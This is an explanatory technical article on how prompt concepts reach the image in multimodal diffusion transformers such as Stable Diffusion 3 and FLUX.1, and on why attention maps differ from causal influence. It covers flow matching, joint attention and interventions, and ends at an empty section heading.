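# Interpreting text-to-image concepts inside multimodal diffusion transformers

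## How a prompt reaches the image in a multimodal diffusion transformer

A multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) is a neural network that generates images from written descriptions. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, it puts the words of the prompt and the patches of the unfinished picture into one sequence, where they all exchange information through a single attention operation. Esser, Kulal and colleagues at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion 3, introduced the design in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image use modified versions of it.

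Researchers who study the internals of these models want to know which concepts in a prompt shape the image, and by what route. Four claims are easy to confuse: that a concept is represented somewhere in the network's activations, that a method can locate it in the image, that it receives attention, and that it causes what appears. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another, largely because of the architecture. For example, if the prompt "a white stop sign" produces a white sign, the colour probably comes from the prompt, since almost every stop sign in photographs is red. But the word "white" can reach the image by several routes.

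### Latents, noise and denoising steps

An MM-DiT works on a latent image, a grid of numbers smaller than the pixel image. A separately trained autoencoder compresses images into this form and turns the finished latent back into pixels. The autoencoder of Esser and colleagues shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers per cell, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The transformer cuts this grid into patches of 2 × 2 cells and makes each patch one image token. Each token therefore covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is also the resolution of any map that scores image tokens for a concept. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has 4,096 tokens, and a 512 × 512 image, the size *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses for its experiments on FLUX.1, has 1,024.

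Training teaches the network to undo noise along a straight line. Let $x_0$ be the latent of a real image and $\epsilon$ a sample of Gaussian noise of the same shape. The two mix in proportions set by a time $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the latent is clean and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. Moving along the line changes $z_t$ at the constant rate $\epsilon - x_0$, which goes by the name of velocity. The network $v_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the time and the text conditioning $c$, and learns to predict that velocity:

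$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

This is flow matching, and its straight-line version is rectified flow. To generate an image, a sampler starts with fresh noise at $t=1$ and moves back towards $t=0$ in small denoising steps, $z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. Esser and colleagues use up to 50 steps. Mazur and colleagues use four with FLUX.1[schnell], a variant trained to imitate a slower model in very few steps.

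The prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta$. When the input is pure noise, it holds no information about $x_0$, so the best available prediction is an average, as Esser and colleagues note. With a prompt, it is the average over images that fit the prompt. For the stop sign, that average is a blur of everything the training data would pair with such a caption, and the text is the only input that carries information about the content. At later steps the half-formed picture also carries this information, which raises the question of when the prompt matters.

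Step counts are a poor guide to noise levels, though. Larger images need more noise to destroy the same content, so Esser and colleagues shift the schedule at 1,024 × 1,024 by replacing $t$ with

$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1+(\alpha-1)t}, \qquad \alpha = 3$$

Halfway through an evenly spaced schedule, $t=0.5$ becomes $t'=0.75$, and the latent is still three-quarters noise, so "the first half of the steps" can cover different noise ranges in different models. The direction of time also varies between papers. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction of FLUX.1 from its public code, uses $z_1$ for the clean latent.

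Most samplers add classifier-free guidance, a method that Esser and colleagues take from Ho and Salimans (2022). The network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text input $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat v = v_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $w=1$, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Esser and colleagues test scales of 1, 2.5 and 5. To train the model to predict without a prompt as well, they zero the output of each of their three text encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%, so about one training step in ten has no text at all.

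Guidance amplifies interventions made only on the prompted run. If an intervention changes that run's predicted velocity by $\delta$, the velocity the sampler follows changes by $w\delta$, where $w$ is the guidance scale. At a scale of 5, the change is five times as large. A change that shifts both runs' predictions equally is not amplified. FLUX.1[dev] doesn't need the second run because it learned through distillation to imitate guided outputs directly, with the guidance scale as an input.

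### How the text gets in

Before the first denoising step, one or more frozen text encoders turn the prompt into vectors. This text encoding stays the same until the image is finished. Models use three forms of conditioning, and a single model may combine them.

The most direct route is a sequence of token encodings, usually from T5, a Google language model whose encoder produces one vector per token. The encoder uses context from both directions, so its vector for "white" already depends on "stop sign", and its vector for "sign" on "white". Esser and colleagues use 77 positions for T5 and another 77 for two CLIP text encoders (CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match captions with images), which makes 154 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. FLUX.1 uses only T5 for its token sequence and reserves 512 positions, nearly all of which hold padding when the prompt is four words long. According to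 Greenberg, FLUX.1 also assigns every text token the same position, (0, 0, 0), while each image token's position gives its place in the grid. The transformer therefore cannot get word order from the text tokens' positions and depends on what the text encoders have already encoded in the vectors.

CLIP contributes in a second way, through one pooled vector for the whole prompt. This vector never enters the attention sequence. The model combines it with an embedding of the time $t$ (and in FLUX.1[dev] of the guidance scale) into a single vector $y$, from which every block computes a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a gate $g$. The mechanism is adaptive layer normalisation. For a sublayer $F$, either attention or the small feed-forward network (MLP) that follows it, the update of a token's vector $h$ is

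$$h \leftarrow h + g(y)\odot F\big((1+\gamma(y))\odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta(y)\big)$$

where LN is ordinary layer normalisation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. All image tokens in a block receive the same $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $g$, so any difference between the patch on the sign and the patch on the sky has to come from what those patches already contain. Esser and colleagues regard the pooled vector as coarse, which is their reason for feeding in the token sequence as well. Coarse or not, it is a route from prompt to image that leaves no entry of its own in the attention matrix. Changing "white" to "red" in the prompt changes $y$ too, and with it every block of the network.

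In Stable Diffusion 3, the T5 and CLIP inputs carry much of the same information. Esser and colleagues replaced the T5 encodings with zeros at generation time and had people compare the results with those of the full model. The version without T5 won 50% of comparisons on visual quality, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering written text. For simple prompts, the CLIP inputs apparently suffice. If a sign stays white after "white" is blanked out among the T5 tokens, that doesn't show the word is irrelevant, because other inputs still carry it.

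Newer systems replace CLIP and T5 with a full language model and wrap the prompt in that model's chat format. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a system whose encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen model trained on both text and images. The encoder's input begins with a system message with instructions to describe features of the image such as colour, quantity, shape, texture and spatial relations. The user's prompt follows, and then the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Qwen-Image uses the hidden states of the last layer as its text encoding. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that the pipeline discards the vectors of the fixed opening but keeps those of the closing markers, which take up five tokens. If each word of "a white stop sign" is one token, the transformer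 receives nine text vectors, five of which don't correspond to any word in the prompt.

Such a language model reads from left to right only. Its vector for "white" cannot depend on the "stop sign" that comes after it, whereas the vector for "sign" can depend on "white", and the closing markers can depend on the entire prompt. So the token whose vector holds a concept need not be the token that spells it. (Inside the transformer the closing markers also draw a disproportionate amount of attention, which makes them attention sinks.)

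### Joint attention

Linear layers bring text encodings and image patches to a common width, 3,072 numbers per token in FLUX.1, and a stack of blocks then processes them. Write $p$ for the matrix of text vectors entering a block and $x$ for the matrix of image vectors, one row per token, after normalisation. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value. In the original MM-DiT block, text and image have separate learned projections for all three, and the block stacks the results:

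$$q = \begin{bmatrix} p\,Q_p \\ x\,Q_x \end{bmatrix},\qquad k = \begin{bmatrix} p\,K_p \\ x\,K_x \end{bmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{bmatrix} p\,V_p \\ x\,V_x \end{bmatrix}$$

A single softmax then runs over the whole sequence, and the output splits back into a text part and an image part:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \begin{bmatrix} o_p \\ o_x \end{bmatrix} = A\,v$$

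Here $d$ is the size of a key. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own projections. Real models also normalise queries and keys to keep training stable, and FLUX.1 rotates them by an angle that encodes position. Neither changes the structure. The matrix $A$ has four parts, depending on whether the query comes from a text or image token and whether the key does.

| Query from | Key and value from | What moves | Label in Li and colleagues |
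|---|---|---|---|
| image | text | prompt information into the picture (text-to-image path) | I2T |
| text | image | picture information into the text vectors (image-to-text path) | T2I |
| text | text | information among words | T2T |
| image | image | information among patches | I2I |

Li and colleagues put the query first when naming a part, so their "I2T" is the part through which text acts on the image. Calling it a text-to-image path, after the direction in which information flows, avoids confusion.

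For one image token $i$ the output is a weighted sum over everything in the sequence:

$$o_{x,i} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} A_{ij}\,v_j \;+\; \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{image}} A_{ik}\,v_k, \qquad \sum_{j} A_{ij} + \sum_{k} A_{ik} = 1$$

Each patch's attention weights over the text and image tokens sum to one, so if a patch puts more weight on its neighbours, less remains for the prompt, even if the prompt is unchanged. Raw percentages are also hard to compare between models. At 512 × 512, FLUX.1 has 512 text positions and 1,024 image tokens, so uniform attention would give the text a third of the total. In Qwen-Image at 1,024 × 1,024, with nine text vectors and 4,096 patches, uniform attention would give the text about 0.2%. A weight $A_{ij}$ sets the proportion in which $v_j$ enters the sum but does not show what $v_j$ contains. The dispute over attention maps as explanations starts from this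 limitation.

Older text-to-image models, among them the first Stable Diffusion versions and SDXL, use a convolutional network called a U-Net and bring in the text by cross-attention. Image features supply the queries, and the text encoding $c$ supplies keys and values:

$$o_x = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x\,Q)(c\,K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) c\,V$$

In cross-attention, the softmax covers only the prompt's words, so each patch's attention weights over the prompt sum to one. The text vectors $c$ are the same in every layer. Layers apply different projections $K$ and $V$, but none of them changes $c$, so the vector for "white" in the last layer is still the one the encoder produced. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) identify this in *ConceptAttention* as the difference between the two families, since an MM-DiT updates its prompt vectors layer after layer. A researcher therefore cannot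 add a word to an MM-DiT's text sequence just to see where it would attend, because the added word would change the image.

Esser and colleagues argue that a fixed text representation is not ideal, and they tested their design, MM-DiT, against alternatives on the same dataset of captioned images. MM-DiT beat a transformer with cross-attention on validation loss, CLIP score and an image-quality metric. Two-way attention between text and image probably doesn't explain this result by itself. A plain diffusion transformer that joins text and image tokens in one sequence, with one shared set of weights, also has two-way attention, and it did worse than the cross-attention model. The separate weights for text and image must account for a large part of MM-DiT's gain. Better images are also only indirect evidence about what the rewritten text vectors contain.

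### Text vectors that change and reset

The vector of a text token inside the transformer needs a name of its own, since it soon stops being the encoding that entered. Call it the text state. If $p_t^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of text states entering block $\ell$ at time $t$, and $x_t^{(\ell)}$ the matrix of image vectors, then

$$p_t^{(0)} = c\,W \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad p_t^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(p_t^{(\ell)},\, x_t^{(\ell)},\, y_t\big)$$

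where $W$ is the linear layer at the entrance and $F_\ell$ stands for everything that block $\ell$ does to the text. Much of the difficulty of interpreting these models follows from the two halves of this line.

The right-hand half makes text states depend on depth and on the image. From the first joint attention onwards, the text state for "white" includes information from the image tokens. Late in generation, when the latent already shows a white sign, a probe that reads "white" from a text state in a deep block may be detecting information that came from the image rather than the prompt. The probe shows that the concept is represented in that state, but the representation may not affect the generated image.

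The transformer starts each denoising step from the same text encoding. In Greenberg's reconstruction of FLUX.1, the sampling loop computes the prompt inputs once and passes them unchanged to every call, and the text states evolve only within a call. Only the latent $z_t$ carries over from one step to the next, so it holds all of the prompt's earlier effects. Changing a text state at one step therefore affects later steps only by changing the latent.

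After the last block, the model drops the text states and computes the velocity from the image tokens alone. A text state therefore influences the output only if its information reaches an image token through attention later in the same step. To study a text state, a researcher has to specify the token, block and step, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Block types and the models under study

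The original double-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in joint attention. Single-stream blocks use one set of weights for both. *ChunkFlow* (2026), a paper on running these models across several processors, describes a single-stream block as joining text and image tokens at the input and treating them as one stream from there on. The attention matrix still has its four parts. Greenberg points out that the single-stream blocks in FLUX.1 also compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, whereas the double-stream blocks feed the result of attention into the MLP.

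| Model | Blocks | Text input |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 (dev, schnell) | 19 double-stream, then 38 single-stream | T5 tokens, pooled CLIP vector |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24 double-stream, 13 of them with an extra image-only attention | CLIP and T5 tokens, pooled CLIP vector |
| Qwen-Image | 60 double-stream | chat-templated Qwen2.5-VL states |

Helbling and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues analyze only the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1, which are 19 of its 57 blocks. *ChunkFlow*'s size formulas, applied to FLUX.1's width with an MLP four times as wide, give roughly 340 million parameters for a double-stream block and 140 million for a single-stream one. The double-stream blocks would then hold a little over half of the model's 12 billion parameters. The 38 single-stream blocks that follow continue to mix text and image information before the model produces the image, and these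 analyses do not cover them.

By late 2026 these are no longer the newest models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the MM-DiT but uses Qwen3-VL as its encoder, also frozen, and an autoencoder that compresses by a factor of 16 in each direction instead of 8. The model has 7 billion parameters, down from 20 billion, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides*. Its open-weight successor, Qwen Image 2.1, has a generator of the same size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, which suggests but doesn't establish that the design is the same. Ideogram 4.0, another current open-weight model, ranked first among open-weight models on the DesignArena leaderboard at the time of The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native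 2K resolution*, but that ranking doesn't show how its text and image tokens interact.

At least one recent release does not use this design. In November 2026 Nvidia opened the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), the model generates visual tokens autoregressively and a decoder then turns them into a picture. Findings about text states that reset at every denoising step have no obvious counterpart in such a model. Some new research still uses the earlier design, however. *MotifFlow* (2026), a style-transfer method from the same month, builds on FLUX.1-dev.

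Experiments on these models need to measure whether the requested content appears in the image, and GenEval is one of two common ways to do so. It has 553 short prompts in six categories (single object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and matching colours to objects), and it scores a model by running an object detector on the generated images and checking the results against the prompts. The best model from Esser and colleagues scored 0.74 overall, 0.89 on colours, and only 0.33 on position. A prompt for a white stop sign would fall under colours.

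CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, and it needs no reference picture or labelled objects. It reduces the whole match to one number, so an image of a red stop sign can still score well on "a white stop sign". In the study by Esser and colleagues, the scoring network, CLIP L/14, is also one of the encoders that feed the generator.

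## Attention weights and causal influence

When FLUX.1 draws a white sign for "a white stop sign", an attention map for "white" that is brightest over the sign doesn't establish on its own that the word made the sign white. Each of the four claims about a prompt concept needs its own evidence.

| Claim about "white" | Meaning | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | an internal vector carries the information "white" | a classifier (a probe) reads it off that vector in new runs |
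| Located | a map picks out the part of the image that is white | the map overlaps with an outline of the sign |
| Attended to | image tokens put attention weight on the token "white" | large entries in that token's column of the attention matrix |
| Influential | the sign would have been less white without it | a second run in which only this one thing differs |

Representing a concept, locating it in the image, receiving attention and influencing the output are separate properties, and none guarantees another. The text states output by the last block may represent "white" perfectly but have no influence on the image, because the model discards them. A segmentation network can locate a sign in the finished picture, though the network played no part in generating it. The pooled CLIP vector can change the sign's colour without receiving any attention.

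### Influence as a difference between two runs

Write $G(c,\epsilon)$ for the image that a sampler produces from prompt $c$ and starting noise $\epsilon$. A rectified-flow sampler adds no new noise along the way, so the same prompt and noise always give the same image, and any difference between two runs with the same noise comes from what the researcher changed. Let $m$ score an image for the concept, for example by the probability that a classifier calls the sign white. The influence of having prompt $c$ instead of $c'$ is then

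$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\,m(G(c,\epsilon)) - m(G(c',\epsilon))\,\big]$$

with the same $\epsilon$ in both terms and an average over many noise samples.

The score $m$ has to measure the concept specifically, because reusing the same noise with a different prompt doesn't keep the rest of the picture the same. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) generated images for 60 pairs of prompts, half of them differing by a simple change of object or word and half by more. With the same noise, the two FLUX.1-dev images in a pair differed by an average of 0.579 on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance on which identical images score 0. The paper describes such images as often entirely different. When the original prompt was used for the first 20% of the steps and the new one for the rest, the distance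 fell to 0.251, but the match with the new prompt also fell (CLIP score 0.311 instead of 0.359). So a counterfactual also has to state the steps at which the change applies.

Changing the prompt is a blunt intervention, because it also alters the neighbouring words' encodings and the pooled vector. $\Delta$ measures the total effect of the word by all routes together. To test one route, a researcher leaves the prompt alone and overwrites a single internal quantity $h$, such as the text state of "white" as it enters block 10 at step 3. Write $G(c,\epsilon;\,h\leftarrow \tilde h)$ for the resulting image. Two experiments are possible, and they answer different questions:

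$$N(h) = m\big(G(c,\epsilon)\big) - m\big(G(c,\epsilon;\,h\leftarrow h_0)\big)$$

$$S(h) = m\big(G(c',\epsilon;\,h\leftarrow h(c,\epsilon))\big) - m\big(G(c',\epsilon)\big)$$

$N$ tests whether the state is necessary by replacing it with a neutral value $h_0$ and measuring how much of the concept disappears. $S$ tests whether the state is sufficient by copying it from a run with the concept into a run without it and measuring whether the concept appears there.

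Both interventions can mislead. If $h_0$ is a vector of zeros, the network may never have received such an input in training, and the sign may lose its colour simply because the whole image is damaged. An average over unrelated prompts is usually safer. A transplanted text state can carry information it has already absorbed from the old, half-finished image, so the new sign could turn white because of a colour in that image.

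### A colour nobody wrote, and a colour in two places

The prompt "a stop sign" normally produces a red sign. The prompt has no "red" token, and so no attention column for it, but a probe might well find "red" in the text state of "sign", and the red region of the image is easy to locate. Since the word "red" can't be removed, a counterfactual has to change something that is present. If the sign is no longer red when "street" replaces "stop", then the word "stop" influenced the colour.

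That result would not show where the model encodes the association between stop signs and red. The text encoder may already put redness into its vectors for "stop sign". Or the text may convey only the kind of sign, and the image side of the transformer may have learned that such signs are red. Swapping words cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same images. An internal intervention could, by subtracting the part of the text states that a probe identifies as "red", leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the sign stays red.

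When the prompt names the colour, as in "a red stop sign", the token "red" may attract attention over the whole sign, and its map may look perfect. If deleting the word leaves the sign just as red, the word has almost no influence on the colour, even though the model represents the colour, locates it and attends to it.

Concepts that sit in several tokens cause a different problem. The text encoder may have copied "white" into its vector for "sign", or the concept may need two tokens together. In an idealised model, with "white" in one or both of two tokens, the experiments come out as follows:

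| Where the concept sits | Remove one carrier | Remove both tokens | Transplant one carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| in one token only | lost | lost | appears |
| a full copy in each of two | stays | lost | appears |
| half in each, both needed | lost | lost | does not appear |

A researcher who removes tokens one at a time would conclude from the middle row that neither token matters, and one who only transplants single tokens would conclude the same from the last row. Such cases are probably common, given how these models split text. Shin and colleagues point out that T5's tokenizer splits "panda" into "pan", "d" and "a", whereas CLIP's keeps it whole. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because nine text vectors have 511 non-empty subsets and FLUX.1 has 512 text positions. Researchers therefore have to choose groups of tokens in advance, and a negative result holds only for those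 groups.

### Causal mediation analysis in earlier models

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted it to Stable Diffusion, which was then a U-Net, and their experiment is a useful model for later ones. They ran each caption three times. The clean run was ordinary generation. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the key word, such as "Van Gogh" in a caption asking for his style, and the image no longer followed the caption. In the restored run, they kept the noise but copied one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted the layer as causal.

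They measured the indirect effect of a layer $a$ with CLIP score:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}_a, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|$$

The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they compared layers by the restored image's score alone. They had people judge the restored images for ten prompts per attribute, then used the lowest average score among the layers that passed as the cut-off. The full test used 168 captions about objects, 560 each about styles and colours, and a further set about actions. They left out viewpoint and counting because the intact model often got these wrong.

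Basu and colleagues counted 70 layers in the U-Net, and the causal ones were spread out and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers, where the text enters, were mostly not causal, and the one in the middle of the network was causal only for actions. The CLIP text encoder had only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Rewriting that layer's output matrix removed styles and objects, but the same edit in the other eleven layers did not. This editing experiment is closer to a test of necessity, and it makes the text-encoder result more convincing than the U-Net result.

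The cross-attention layers are necessary together, because the prompt enters this U-Net through them and blocking them all would cut the image off from the text. But the experiment shows that restoring one of them while the others still receive a corrupted prompt is seldom sufficient, which resembles the last row of the table above.

Finding that a layer is causal also doesn't show that it stores knowledge, although the paper's title suggests it does. Copying the network's final output at every step would reproduce the clean image exactly, but nobody would say that the output stores knowledge of Van Gogh. Activations near the end of the network similarly contain much of the picture itself. Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire text embedding and found that some layers could still bring the image close to the original. They concluded that these layers can bypass the text conditioning.

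*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing works for early versions of Stable Diffusion but generalises less well to SDXL and DeepFloyd. An MM-DiT differs from the early models even more than SDXL does, because its text states change within the network. In addition, each token in FLUX.1's T5 encoder attends to the tokens on both sides of it, whereas a token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single causal state at the last subject token.

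### From cross-attention maps to joint attention maps

Interventions are expensive, and attention weights come free with every run. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, wanted to know which parts of an image each word influences most, and they considered measuring this directly. Gradients would have needed a backward pass for every pixel through all the steps, and in pilot experiments even small perturbations of the input gave very different images. So they used attention as a substitute. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), takes the cross-attention weights on word $j$, enlarges them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, and adds them up over denoising steps $t$, layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

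$$D_j[x,y] = \sum_{t,\ell,h} \mathrm{upscale}\big(A^{(t,\ell,h)}_{\,\cdot\, j}\big)[x,y]$$

A threshold at a fixed fraction of the map's maximum turns it into an outline, and 0.4 worked best.

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0. For nouns, outlines from its maps overlapped reasonably well with hand-drawn ones, with a mean intersection over union of up to 64.8%. To cover other parts of speech, they collected 2,800 word-prompt pairs and had three people rate each map. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored about "good", and those for adverbs and numerals closer to "fair". They say the ratings are meant to show that the maps are plausible. Both tests assess where the maps locate a word in the image, and neither checks whether the image would have been different without the word.

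Summing over everything also gives all heads equal weight. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead scores each head for its relevance to a visual concept and aggregates attention maps only from selected heads.

In an MM-DiT, the same map comes from the text-to-image part of the joint attention matrix. The column for word $j$ is averaged over steps, blocks and heads, and its entries are arranged on the patch grid. Every block uses the same grid, so the maps don't need rescaling between layers. However, the values mean something different, because the softmax now covers image tokens as well as words.

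The following is illustrative arithmetic. Suppose one patch compares its query with eight text keys, and "white" has a logit (the score before the softmax) of 3 while the other seven have 0. In cross-attention its weight is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+7} = \frac{20.1}{27.1} \approx 74\%$$

Add 1,024 image keys with logit 0, as many as a 512 × 512 image has in FLUX.1, and the weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+7+1024} = \frac{20.1}{1051.1} \approx 1.9\%$$

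The patch still matches "white" equally well, but its attention weight on the word is 39 times smaller. Dividing that weight by the total weight on text, about 2.6%, gives 74% again and makes the map comparable with DAAM. But the division also hides how little of the patch's attention goes to text.

### What the joint attention matrix contains

Shin and colleagues examined all four parts of this matrix in the Stable Diffusion 3 family and FLUX.1. They name the parts by direction of flow, so their "T2I" is what Li and colleagues label "I2T". In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the matrix covers 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. The image-to-image part showed the scene's layout and geometry. The text-to-text part was close to an identity matrix because most tokens attended to themselves, but it also had strong signals at special tokens such as the end-of-text marker.

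Both cross-modal parts can produce a map for a word, but the text-to-image path gave sharper maps. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. On the text-to-image path, each patch has its own softmax, so many patches can put a high weight on "white" at once. On the image-to-text path, the word is the query and the patches share a total weight of at most one, so each patch of a large object gets little weight.

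Maps got noisier as the models got larger. To find the blocks with clean maps, the study used the segmentation system Grounded SAM2 to outline objects in images generated from 100 prompts, then ranked blocks by how well their maps matched the outlines. It repeated the ranking with slightly blurred maps.

| Model | Best five blocks, raw | Best five blocks, blurred | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
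| SD3 Medium (2B parameters) | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 | 5 |
| SD3.5 Medium (2.2B) | 7, 8, 5, 9, 6 | 7, 9, 8, 5, 10 | 4 |
| SD3.5 Large (8B) | 18, 16, 29, 21, 14 | 18, 21, 20, 24, 16 | 3 |
| FLUX.1-dev (12B) | 11, 50, 18, 13, 10 | 18, 17, 12, 14, 11 | 2 |

In the large models, some blocks contain a usable map despite the noise. The very early and late blocks were noisy in every model. A DAAM-style average over all blocks mixes these with the good ones, so a map that looks bad may only reflect the averaging. However, the ranking measures how well the maps show location, and the blocks with the clearest maps may not be the most influential. Shin and colleagues also observed that overwriting image queries and keys with those from another run affects the final image more in later blocks.

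Another experiment transplanted attention weights from a run with the prompt "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain" into a run with an empty prompt. Transplanting only the image-to-image weights preserved the geometry of the scene, transplanting only the text-to-text weights did almost nothing, and transplanting the full matrix came closest to the original image. This is a single illustrated example, but it does test sufficiency, and it suggests that much of the layout is in the weights between image patches, which the attention maps for individual words don't show.

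### From attention to influence

Inferring that a word shaped an image region because the region attended to it requires three assumptions. The attention weight must measure how much information moves, the token must represent its word at that layer, and the prompt's influence on the region through other routes must be negligible.

A token's contribution to a patch depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In one head, token $j$ adds $A_{ij}v_j$ to the output for patch $i$, before a projection and the block's gate. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The first contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the second a vector of length 0.20, more than three times as long. A map of attention weights would rank these two tokens in the wrong order. Attention sinks, such as the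 closing markers in Qwen-Image's chat template, are the obvious place to look for this mismatch between weight and contribution.

Tang and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the role of the value vectors, although it had another purpose. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", froze all the cross-attention maps, and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Since the weights were identical in all three runs, the differences must have come through the value vectors. Shin and colleagues' editing experiments show a related problem in MM-DiTs. If the full attention matrix from a "panda" prompt is reused with a "dragon" prompt, the weights for later words are applied to the wrong value vectors, because T5 uses three tokens for "panda" and one for "dragon". This can change the image in unintended ways.

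One improvement is to measure the length of $A_{ij}v_j$ or of its sum over a group of tokens. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this for multimodal language models and finds that text contributes more than images. It also adds a small constant to the attention scores of the weaker input and reports that the model gets better at detecting conflicts between inputs, by 18% when the inputs are text and images. Only the second experiment tests influence, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or may be cancelled by another token's contribution.

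It is less clear whether a token still stands for its word, because the encoder has already mixed in context and each block can mix in more. Shin and colleagues saw T5 maps for "blue sky" extend to the ocean, apparently because the ocean is also blue. They call T5's maps more precise than CLIP's in their main text, but describe CLIP's as more localised in their appendix. However, a text-to-text part close to the identity means that text tokens exchange little with one another inside the transformer, and the maps still line up with the right objects even in FLUX.1's single-stream blocks. This is decent evidence that many tokens keep some connection to their word, but it doesn't show that they carry nothing else. A token can pick up picture information through the image-to-text path even when its text-to-text row looks like the identity.

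The assumption that other routes are negligible is the weakest. The pooled CLIP vector bypasses attention, and other tokens may hold copies of the concept. A patch can also get "white" from neighbouring patches that received it from the text several blocks earlier, or from the latent, which carries it over from an earlier denoising step. The patch may then put very little weight on "white" because the word has already influenced it.

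A map can even look convincing for something that isn't in the picture. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, study attribution maps, DAAM among them, that highlight a dog when the query is "cat". They trace this to overlapping text embeddings. If a map $V$ depends linearly on the embedding of the query, and the unit-length embeddings of $A$ (dog) and $B$ (cat) have an angle $\theta$ between them, then

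$$V_B = \cos\theta\; V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

where $V_{B\perp A}$ is the map for the part of "cat" that is unrelated to "dog". The first term is a faint copy of the dog's map, which they call the ghost signal. It need not be very faint: among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest 0.10. The linear formula fits attention only in part. In a U-Net without extra key normalisation, it holds for the logits of a cross-attention layer but not for the weights after the softmax. In an MM-DiT, the text states have also moved away from the original embeddings, so the formula is a reason for suspicion there and not a proof.

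### What can be said for attention maps

The best defence of attention maps is that they show where a word could act, not how much effect it had. Within one block, the text-to-image path is the only direct connection between a text token and a patch, and nothing passes along it where the weight is zero. The shovel experiment also supports this reading. The map for "rusty" covered the shed, and the shed changed when "wooden" replaced "rusty". The map correctly located this side effect, but no one could have predicted from the weights that the shed would turn into wood.

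Maps also predict some failures. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts that name two things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 71.7–77.5% of the images when the maps of the two nouns overlapped little, but in only 9.8–36% when they overlapped a lot. The overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since if the model draws one animal for two words, the maps of both words would cover that animal. This doesn't matter for finding faulty images, but someone who wants to repair the model would have to change the attention and see whether the second animal appears.

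### Raising the weight on text

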